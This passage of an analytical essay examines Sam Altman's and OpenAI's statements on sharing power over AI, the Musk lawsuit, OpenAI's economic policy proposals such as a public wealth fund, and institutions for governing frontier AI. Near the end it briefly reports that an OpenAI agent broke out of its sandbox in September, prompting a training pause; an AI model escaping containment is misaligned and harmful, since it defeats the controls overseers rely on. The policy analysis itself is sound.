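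On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman gave OpenAI's board a very different reason for releasing a model that people could run on their own computers. In an email that became public through the lawsuit and that Willison (2026) reproduced, he proposed releasing one about as capable as GPT-3 before Stability, a rival that released its models openly, or someone else did. He argued that this would discourage rivals from publishing models of similar strength and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

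This email is the most damaging document for Altman's later argument. The release would have widened access by giving more people a model to use. But one of its aims was to leave fewer companies able to build competing models, and power over AI depends a good deal on how many such companies there are. This is only one email, and executives often describe a generous plan to their board in terms of self-interest. Altman may have had other motives he saw no need to list. Even so, he presented weaker competition as an advantage when writing privately to the people who were supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission.

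### The New Delhi speech

Altman made nearly the whole argument of the April post at an AI summit in India on 19 February 2026, seven weeks before the attack on his home. He called democratization "the only fair and safe path forward" and said that centralizing the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) has the transcript.

Altman was also franker in New Delhi about the drawbacks of sharing control. He said some people would accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", and he thought nobody should. Sharing control means some things will go wrong, but he considered that worth accepting to avoid one enormous, permanent failure. He also said people needed "agency and power" in addition to tools and wealth. That goes well beyond his May 2025 letter, in which he mostly offered tools.

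His warning about a single country is hard to reconcile with the 2024 opinion piece, which presented American leadership as the only alternative to authoritarian rule. The two are compatible if a coalition of democracies does not count as a single country. The setting is also relevant, since he was speaking in India, where more than 100 million people used ChatGPT every week and few listeners would have welcomed American dominance.

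Altman expected that people would probably need superintelligence's help to design fair ways of governing it. Under that plan, the labs would build the technology first, and everyone else would learn afterwards how to share control of it.

### How Musk v. Altman ended

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's founding mission. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that he had sued too late. The German broadcaster DW reported that the jury took only two hours to decide. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

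The jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations, according to the verdict form cited in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations had no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. After the verdict, he stressed that the court had made no finding on breach of charitable trust, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

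Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would struggle, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. The judgment therefore doesn't help anyone decide whether OpenAI stuck to its mission, and the emails are more useful for that.

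### A steady belief or a convenient theme?

Altman's defenders can say that he has always held the same belief and changed only his view of how to act on it. Their strongest evidence is the 2015 emails, in which he wrote about individual empowerment when OpenAI had no product and no investors. He repeated some of the phrases almost word for word a decade later. In New Delhi he said that AI should "extend individual human will", much as the founders had in 2015. Some of the changes also have innocent explanations. As Altman wrote in 2025, the founders had not considered products, and a chatbot let OpenAI give people access to AI without giving away the science behind it.

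But those early emails were part of a pitch for support from Musk, who already feared that a rival would end up in control of AGI. The theme has been useful to OpenAI ever since. Musk thought the whole point of the 2015 announcement was to attract talent. In 2024 the case for democratic AI came with a request for more data centers, and in 2025 Altman cited broad availability as a reason to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. In the April principles he justified OpenAI's huge purchases of compute by citing its belief in universal prosperity.

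None of this proves insincerity, since people can profit from things they believe. OpenAI's behavior when sharing power would have gone against its interests is more informative. The company published less as its research became more valuable, and it dropped the cap on returns when it needed more capital. It kept the nonprofit in control, but only after two attorneys general got involved. In 2022 Altman was willing to use openness to keep new competitors from getting funded.

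Altman's record suggests that he has consistently wanted as many people as possible to use AI and opposed letting Musk, Google or a dictatorship control it. His support for giving outsiders power over OpenAI appears less consistent. He proposed a board of five in 2015, OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave the public no role, and by May 2025 choices for ChatGPT's users had replaced the audits and consultations of 2023. The demand that democratic processes outrank AI companies is the part of the April post with the least basis in his earlier statements.

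## Which economic policies did OpenAI propose?

In the April post, Altman asked for new policy to get people through a difficult economic transition, but he gave no details. OpenAI's policy paper provides them in a 13-page list of 20 ideas. The company's newsletter *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes each in one line. Eleven are about the economy and nine are about safety and oversight, such as audits of the most capable models.

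OpenAI's paper ends its list of risks with power and wealth "becoming more concentrated instead of more widely shared", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. Its economic proposals deal mainly with wealth, and most would spread income or access to AI. The clearest exception is a formal say for workers in how AI is used at work, which would give them some control over employers but not over AI labs.

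### Taxes and safety nets

OpenAI expects AI to move income from wages to profits. The American government depends heavily on taxing wages, so this could "erode the tax base" that pays for public pensions, health cover for poorer people, food aid and housing assistance, according to OpenAI's paper, as quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also warned that revenue could drop just when more people needed help. It noted that labour's share of income had already been falling for decades, but said the extent and timing were uncertain.

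OpenAI suggested that lawmakers rely more on taxing capital. Its options include higher taxes on "capital gains at the top", on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly new taxes on automated labour (Fortune, 2026). Firms that keep and retrain their staff would get wage-linked incentives similar to existing ones for research and development, according to PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base*.

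Automated labour would be the hardest of these to tax. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), Bill Gates proposed in 2017 that robots be taxed much as human employees are. But an AI model that lets five people do the work of ten does not replace workers one for one, as a robot might, so a tax office would struggle to measure how much labour it had replaced. A tax on sustained AI-driven returns looks more promising. If it fell only on profits above the level that made investing worthwhile, it would do little to discourage investment. It would also fall hardest on any lab that gained lasting market power, which might be OpenAI.

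For people who lose work, OpenAI wants existing programmes to function properly first. It then proposes raising unemployment payments and wage insurance automatically when measures of job displacement reach preset thresholds, and phasing out the extra support once conditions stabilise, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Wage insurance makes up part of the difference in pay when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* reported that the measures would include unemployment rates and signs of displacement in particular regions or industries.

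This design would speed up the response, since Congress would not have to pass a new law during a crisis. The trigger is harder to get right, because unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions and the figures don't show why people lost their jobs. That may not matter much, since a laid-off clerk needs help whatever the cause. A worse problem is that AI could lower pay or eliminate entry-level jobs without raising unemployment enough to trigger help. Taxpayers would presumably pay for it, so whoever set the thresholds would face pressure to set them high.

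### A four-day week

OpenAI proposed that governments encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week "with no loss in pay" while keeping output and service at the same level, according to a passage quoted by NDTV. If a trial worked, the saved hours would become a permanently shorter week, paid time off that workers could bank, or both.

To match the output of a 40-hour week in 32 hours, workers would have to produce 25% more per hour. Employers would pay the same wages for the same output, so the whole gain would go to staff as free time. This is a generous way to share the benefits of AI, but a company could instead dismiss a fifth of its staff, leave the rest on 40 hours and keep the savings. Whether many employers would choose the shorter week therefore depends on the size of the incentive and on who pays for it. The proposal also suits programmers, who may finish early with AI's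 help, better than night nurses, who still have to be on the ward.

### Access to AI and electricity

In its policy paper, OpenAI calls for a "right to AI". The Decoder reported that OpenAI described access to AI, like literacy or electricity, as necessary for taking part in the economy. The right would give schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities affordable access to foundational models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*.

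OpenAI wrote in a Semafor opinion piece, *To get AI right, it should be a right*, that the right to AI did not mean "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". There are good safety reasons for that limit. But OpenAI later warned in *The Participation Economy*, a paper for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, that AI could add to incumbents' advantages if only the largest institutions could afford the most capable agents. A school with a basic chatbot and a bank with thousands of the best agents would both have access to AI, and the gap between them could still grow.

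If governments fulfilled the right by buying access for everyone who could not afford it, much of the money would go to AI companies, including OpenAI. If companies instead had to offer a free or cheap service, they would pay for it themselves.

OpenAI has an even plainer interest in its proposal to build the electricity grid faster, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) listed among the main recommendations. Governments and private companies would work together to expand the energy supply for AI. How they split the cost is important because households can end up paying for new power lines through their bills unless regulators charge the data centers that need them. More electricity would allow more compute, which should make AI cheaper and easier to get. However, the companies that own the data centers would control the additional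 compute, so the proposal could widen access but also concentrate power.

### How much would a public wealth fund pay?

The Next Web called the public wealth fund the most radical proposal in the paper. The government would create a national fund, and AI companies would contribute part of its starting capital. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that adopt the technology, then pay the returns directly to citizens. The closest American precedent is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. A person familiar with Altman's talks with the Trump administration told Semafor that he had in mind a hybrid of the Alaska fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

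No emergency would have to trigger the payments. They would depend on how much the fund owned, what share of its value it paid out each year and how many people received the money:

payment per person = size of fund × payout rate ÷ number of people

Assuming the fund holds $1 trillion, pays out 4% a year and divides the money equally among 340 million people, it would distribute $40 billion a year, or about $118 per person.

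Only the size of the fund changes in the table; the payout rate and population stay the same. The smallest fund holds 5% of OpenAI, the stake the company has suggested giving the government. Its value is based on the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The Fulcrum estimated that 5% stakes in OpenAI and other large companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would be worth around $800 billion. The largest figure is the estimate for Senator Bernie Sanders' bill in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

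| What the fund holds | Size | Yearly payout at 4% | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 |
| 5% of the main AI companies | $800 billion | $32 billion | $94 |
| Round-number example | $1 trillion | $40 billion | $118 |
| 50% of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $824 |

Sanders' office assumed a 5% payout, which raises the last figure to more than $1,000, still too little to replace a salary. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. At a 4% payout, the $1 trillion fund would distribute about a third of one percent of that amount each year. Giving everyone $1,000 a month at the same rate would require a fund of about $102 trillion.

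The fund would also need money each year to pay citizens. Fortune (2026) asked how the government would earn income from its shares, who would choose the investments and what would happen if prices fell. Earning income from AI shares could be especially hard, because fast-growing companies tend to spend their cash on expansion instead of paying dividends. A fund that held mostly such shares would have to sell some every year. Investing in a wider range of businesses, as OpenAI suggested, would reduce this problem but would also tie the fund less closely to AI's profits.

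A yearly payment would give citizens no say over AI companies. Shares can carry rights to part of the profits and to vote on directors and major decisions, but some shares have no vote. A fund that held only non-voting shares could pay every American without having any influence over which models OpenAI released. If the shares did carry votes, the fund's managers would cast them, so the public's influence would depend on who appointed the managers and what instructions they had. Even then, a 5% holding would seldom decide a vote, especially at OpenAI, where the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has formal control.

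### Is the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism"?

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, sharply criticized the paper the day it came out. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quoted his argument that the ideas were huge political undertakings that would not emerge by themselves. Read that way, he wrote, "this is comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism." He meant that a company can look responsible by praising distant reforms while nobody passes rules. He thought OpenAI should redirect the industry's political money and lobbying skill towards enacting such an agenda.

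OpenAI introduced the ideas as "a starting point for discussion" that others could refine, challenge or choose among democratically. Altman told Axios that some of the ideas would be good and some bad. This is a fair answer to complaints that the paper is vague, but it doesn't address Leicht's complaint about what OpenAI would do to get the ideas enacted.

Other specialists were kinder about the content. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, agreed with OpenAI that governments were behind and thought the paper deserved serious attention. But she called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the outcome and did not want the conversation to start and end with the company. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, had heard nearly all of it in the Senate's AI sessions of 2023 and 2024. She saw the problem as the gap between naming solutions and building mechanisms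 to achieve them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found the paper more concrete than OpenAI's previous ones, though he noted that a political group funded by OpenAI's president was attacking a politician who had sponsored similar safety rules.

Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, linked the paper to the pressure of OpenAI's upcoming stock market listing. Noema, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, also suspected self-interest but considered the proposals more visionary and comprehensive than anything governments had produced. These views can both be right, because OpenAI has reason to reassure the public before it sells shares, but the tax changes it proposed to do so would cost its shareholders money if Congress adopted them.

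### The grants

To keep the discussion going, OpenAI promised an inbox for feedback, a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants, and a workshop in Washington that would open in May. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Grant applicants had until 28 June. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required them to name the proposal that they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge", which left room for critics.

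On 17 August, OpenAI announced 14 grants in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). They total $1 million, or about $71,000 each on average, plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. All went to projects led by organisations. OpenAI named no individual fellows and did not mention the Washington workshop. It said its call for proposals drew more than 400 responses, the same figure it had given earlier, so it is unclear how many of the original responses were feedback and how many were funding applications.

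The winners come from across the political spectrum, as Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, noted. Several are working on gaps in the policy paper:

- The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will match signs of job disruption to policy responses, which could help with the thresholds for safety nets.
- The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out after broad changes in an occupation, so that help need not wait for national unemployment to rise.
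- The Tax Foundation will compare ways of taxing an economy with more AI in it.
- The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare forms of ownership, from employee shares to social wealth funds.
- The Abundance Institute will study how American states can expand their power supply in ways that also benefit local people.

The projects run for six months, and their results are due in 2027. The research is useful, but it falls well short of the political campaign Leicht asked for.

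### Public stakes in AI companies

The wealth fund proposal advanced furthest politically. Altman had raised the idea of a government stake with the Trump administration in 2025, before the policy paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. On 2 June 2026 Sanders announced a much bolder plan, and Altman met him soon afterwards. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) called the meeting a perhaps surprising overture from Altman.

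Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and give the public half of the largest ones. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, pointed out that the companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. A company with 100 shares, for example, would have to issue another 100 to give the government a half stake, which would halve its existing owners' stake. Those owners would therefore pay for the fund. Sanders' office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI valuations fell. The government would have no purchase price to lose, but the public's dividend would still shrink.

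The biggest difference between Sanders' bill and OpenAI's proposal is who has control. Under the bill, a seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Fortune (2026) reported that the public would also get seats on company boards. The bill would therefore spread control as well as income, though the commissioners would exercise most of that control on the public's behalf. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

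OpenAI's own offer became public in June, and on 2 July the Financial Times reported that the company might donate 5% of its shares to the government. OpenAI hoped that other labs would do the same, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would. Trump had said that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". The government had already taken a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Intel's shares had since risen by nearly 400%. It acquired that stake under an existing law, but Axios expected a deal with the AI labs to need an act of Congress.

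A stake could also weaken public control. Axios pointed out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, a kind of decision the White House was making at the time. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raised a similar objection to public ownership in general, that it entangles company profits with the public interest. Governments already have some of this conflict because they collect taxes from AI companies and want the jobs, but owning shares would increase it. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, suggested a simpler way to share the money: "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax would raise revenue from every profitable lab without making the government a shareholder in any of them, and OpenAI had included higher corporate taxes among its own options in April.

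The Hoover Institution cited recent polling in which most American workers supported some kind of AI investment fund or dividend. By early December 2026, neither the Sanders bill nor the White House talks had led to a fund or dividend.

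## Which institutions would decide the rules for AI?

Since 2023, Altman and OpenAI have proposed setting the rules for AI through legislatures, an international agency, agreements among AI labs, and public consultation. They have been more specific about what these bodies should achieve than about who would sit on them or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Legislatures and courts

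A legislature best fits Altman's demand in his April post that the democratic process stay more powerful than companies. Voters choose its members and can remove them, and it can use fines, licences and bans to force a company to obey. Its weakness is that it answers to only one country.

Altman wants some legislation. In a 14 September 2026 post on X, he supported uniform federal safety requirements for the most capable models, according to the Chinese journalist 李 in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*.

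Congress could not review every training run, so it would have to give the daily work to a regulator. Much would then depend on who appointed the regulator's head and whether its staff understood the models well enough to challenge a lab's engineers. Altman has said little about this, although a regulator would probably make most of the decisions he calls "key".

Courts can compel companies too, but they only decide the cases people bring and have to apply existing law. The verdict in Musk v. Altman, for example, was based on timing and did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. A judge would have even less law to apply if someone sued to stop a lab from training a dangerously capable model, unless a legislature had first set a limit.

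### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI made its most detailed proposal about institutions in *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The new authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a lab complied with safety standards, and restrict how widely the lab deployed a model.

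The three founders wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI model may say, to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need a licence or audit. The founders suggested that companies first adopt some of the future agency's requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries then enforce them.

The agency was also meant to support coordination among the leading projects. Governments could merge many of them into one, or the labs could agree to limit how much the best models improved each year. A yearly limit is more demanding than an audit because it would slow down even a lab that had passed every test.

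OpenAI did not say who would run the agency. If the agency followed the IAEA's model, its members would be governments, and a board made up of some of those governments would make most decisions. A company would then be represented only through its own government, which is close to what Altman asked for in the April post.

However, the IAEA is weaker than the comparison suggests. It inspects countries under agreements they have accepted, and it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. If it finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Those five are also the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. They include the United States and China, home to the leading AI labs. An exact copy of the IAEA would therefore have the least power over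 those labs, even though they are the companies it would most need to control.

Inspectors also need something they can measure. In 2023 OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", and large data centers are hard to hide. But its founders also wrote that superintelligence was becoming cheaper to build every year and that the number of organisations building it was rising rapidly. If so, a fixed compute threshold would cover fewer of the dangerous projects each year. The agency could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then start to regulate the smaller developers that OpenAI wanted to leave alone.

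Altman used a different comparison in his 2024 opinion piece, citing the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers as one example of how to set world norms, Fortune (2024) reported. This private nonprofit coordinates internet addresses. Governments advise it, while businesses, engineers and other groups help choose its board. It has power because companies need a contract with it to sell many of the best-known kinds of web address. AI labs don't need a contract with anyone to train a model, so a similar body for AI would need another source of leverage, perhaps the supply of chips. Altman granted that "identifying the right decision-making body is important" but thought the main point was that democratic AI was ahead.

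In February 2026 Altman returned to the comparison with the atomic agency, telling an audience in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA" and that it should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Speed is hard to combine with broad representation. An agency that needs nearly 200 governments to agree on each new rule will be slow, but letting a small board or technical staff act alone would require most countries to give up their say in advance. Altman didn't say which he preferred.

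In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gave the international organisation a more ambitious purpose, which was to help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. Altman and his co-author, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argued that commercial and national competition made it hard for anyone to slow down alone. The 2023 statement had listed powers to inspect and restrict, but the June plan described an organisation that "helps coordinate", which could slow down only those who agreed to it.

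The plan also leaves governments little time to act. Its first goal is to build an automated AI researcher, and OpenAI thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. It expected AI research by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. OpenAI wants to build such a system because it believes its researchers will need AI's help with alignment. Even if that is right, governments would have less than two years to create an organisation that could slow the process down, and treaties usually take longer.

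Altman took the idea to the United Nations on 23 September. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Security Council that day. Altman and Amodei called for international safety standards and shared testing, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN*. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* reported that Altman also told the Council nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control.

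The main obstacle was the American government. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported President Trump's statement that the United States "rejects" global action. Without American consent, an agency could inspect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google only if the companies invited it in. Only the voluntary step from the 2023 plan remained, and Altman spent most of the autumn on it.

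### Rules that the labs write together

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already suggested that the leading labs agree on shared safety principles and exchange safety research. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day.

In his post of 14 September, Altman saw no need for the industry to wait for legislation, according to 李's summary. OpenAI had begun to write safety cases before any reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model substantially more capable. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Altman wanted other labs to do the same under common standards for misalignment, monitoring and security.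 He also thought the labs should set up a standards body and explore independent audits, even if the government took no part. He stressed that "pacing" did not mean stopping.

The Information reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were by then discussing such a body. Altman told OpenAI's staff that global coordination would require governments, but that the labs should first do what they could themselves.

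A day after the post, Altman spoke at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. He said the world was right to fear that some AI companies "could get too much power" and push their worldview on people, according to *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026). He also said that no company should make its safety depend on what its rivals do. Martin (2026), in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*, took his appearance as support for self-regulation, and The Irish Times ran a similar headline, *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026).

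Altman had endorsed federal requirements the day before, so calling his whole position "self-regulation" is a little unfair. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went much further at the same conference, saying that AI needed no new regulations. Still, Altman was telling people they were right to fear the power of a few AI companies, and the remedy he could offer immediately was a set of standards written by those companies.

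### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

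The complaint relies mainly on the public statements of 12 September. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. American antitrust law prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, but rivals may lawfully reach the same view. Altman, Musk and Hassabis showed that they shared Amodei's opinion by endorsing his essay on the day he published it. To win, the plaintiffs will probably have to prove that the companies also agreed to act on that opinion together.

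The plaintiffs object to private rules, which they say "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies controlled its safety.

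The plaintiffs' view of who should make the rules is close to the April post's. Their argument that a competitive market will produce responsible behaviour is less convincing. A lab that delays a model for safety reasons bears the cost immediately, while everyone, including its rivals' customers, benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. Competition gives labs a reason to prevent accidents that would embarrass them, but a much weaker reason to prevent a disaster that any lab might cause.

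Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and wrote in his essay that the government should mediate the labs' discussions "or at least enable" them. If officials approved or supervised the discussions, the labs would run less legal risk, and the public would at least have a representative with some authority over the outcome.

The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because each company can judge when testing is appropriate, the signatories took on little that a regulator could enforce.

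### A limit on superintelligence

Altman made his most ambitious proposal for shared standards on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a joint statement with the company's president, Greg Brockman. They start from the belief that AI should maximise human empowerment and leave people in control, and treat this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Early that month, Altman had written on X that the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress".

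The two men propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement that a lab show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make this commitment.

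To compare models, they suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂ … pₙ that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

If the model gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it chose at random among eight equally likely options. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no lab could go below without permission.

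One advantage of the measure is that it is a single number that takes little compute to calculate. It also improves smoothly, whereas many benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. Constantin reported that OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity would be harder to use as a rule for several companies. Scores depend on the test text, so every lab would need to use the same passages, and an independent party would have to keep them secret so that no lab could train on them. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, which a regulator would have to correct for. More seriously, a model can become much more useful after its basic training, when developers teach it to reason at length or give it tools, so two models with equal perplexity might differ greatly in what they could do. Perplexity also gives no obvious way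 to tell how far a model is ahead of people, which is what the proposed limit is about.

Altman and Brockman seem aware that a single number cannot be enough, because they would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a better test of human control, but it requires judgement, so the result would depend on who applied it.

Constantin noted that the statement does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The educational technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is too harsh about the principle, because a limit that rises over time can still constrain labs at any given moment. But he was right about the proposal as it stood on 30 November,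 since a lab could endorse all of it without changing its next training run.

The statement also shows how hard it is for a lab to be cautious alone. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It now argues for shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. This is in tension with Altman's remark at Dreamforce that safety should not depend on rivals, but the two positions are compatible. A lab may have a duty to pause when its own model is dangerous, whatever others do, and still need shared rules to pause for long.

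An agreed limit is also in tension with the concern about power in the April post. In the same statement, OpenAI says competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A limit would reduce competition among the leading labs. Smaller labs could catch up while the leaders waited, unless the leaders protected their position by writing safeguards that only rich companies could afford. Newcomers would therefore want a seat on the standards body, but the talks The Information described involved three of the largest developers.

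### Asking the public directly

OpenAI has also tried to consult people without going through governments or companies. In the 2023 statement that proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, and that users should have a lot of control over their own AI within those limits. The founders admitted that they did not know how to design a process for making these decisions and promised to experiment.

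Three days later OpenAI announced "Democratic inputs to AI", which offered ten grants of $100,000 each. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI chose the ten winners, who recruited their own participants and tried different methods. Some used language models to run or summarise group discussions and to look for statements that people with opposing views could accept. The experiments produced prototypes and lessons about method. In January 2024 OpenAI responded by setting up a team to collect public input on its models' behaviour, but it did not agree to let any of the ten processes decide a rule.

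In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey about the Model Spec, its rulebook for how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked alternative answers to the same prompts, many of them on contested subjects. OpenAI compared their preferences with the answers the Model Spec favoured and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI revised some passages and decided against other changes.

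This gave people outside the company a real if modest influence, since it changed its rules after asking them. But 1,000 people are very few to represent the world. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and once researchers divide it among many countries, each national group is too small for them to conclude much. The choice of prompts also limits participants' influence, because people who compare answers about politics or medical advice have no chance to object to how large a model OpenAI trains or how soon it releases one.

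OpenAI also kept the final decision, so it could survey people and still refuse what they wanted. To give those people a share of control, OpenAI would have to promise in advance to follow the results within some defined area, or let an outside body enforce them.

### Would the labs' own rules meet Altman's standard?

The table compares the four by whom they represent and how much force they have.

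| Who decides | Whom they represent | What they would decide | Can they compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national legislature | Voters in one country | Any rule within its legal powers | Yes, through fines, licences and bans |
| An international agency | Member governments | Safety rules for projects above a threshold | Only if governments give it that power |
| The labs together | The companies that join | Safety standards and capability thresholds | Only while members choose to comply, or if they sign a binding contract |
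| People whom OpenAI consults | A sample that OpenAI or its grantees select | Preferences about model behaviour | No |

Altman wrote in the April post that a few AI labs should not make the most consequential decisions, and how capable superintelligence should be allowed to become is surely one of them. If the labs decided this among themselves, they would fail his test even if every lab acted in good faith. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* set the same standard more bluntly, saying that no "company or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic architecture of society. A standards body run by the largest developers could closely resemble an oligopoly.

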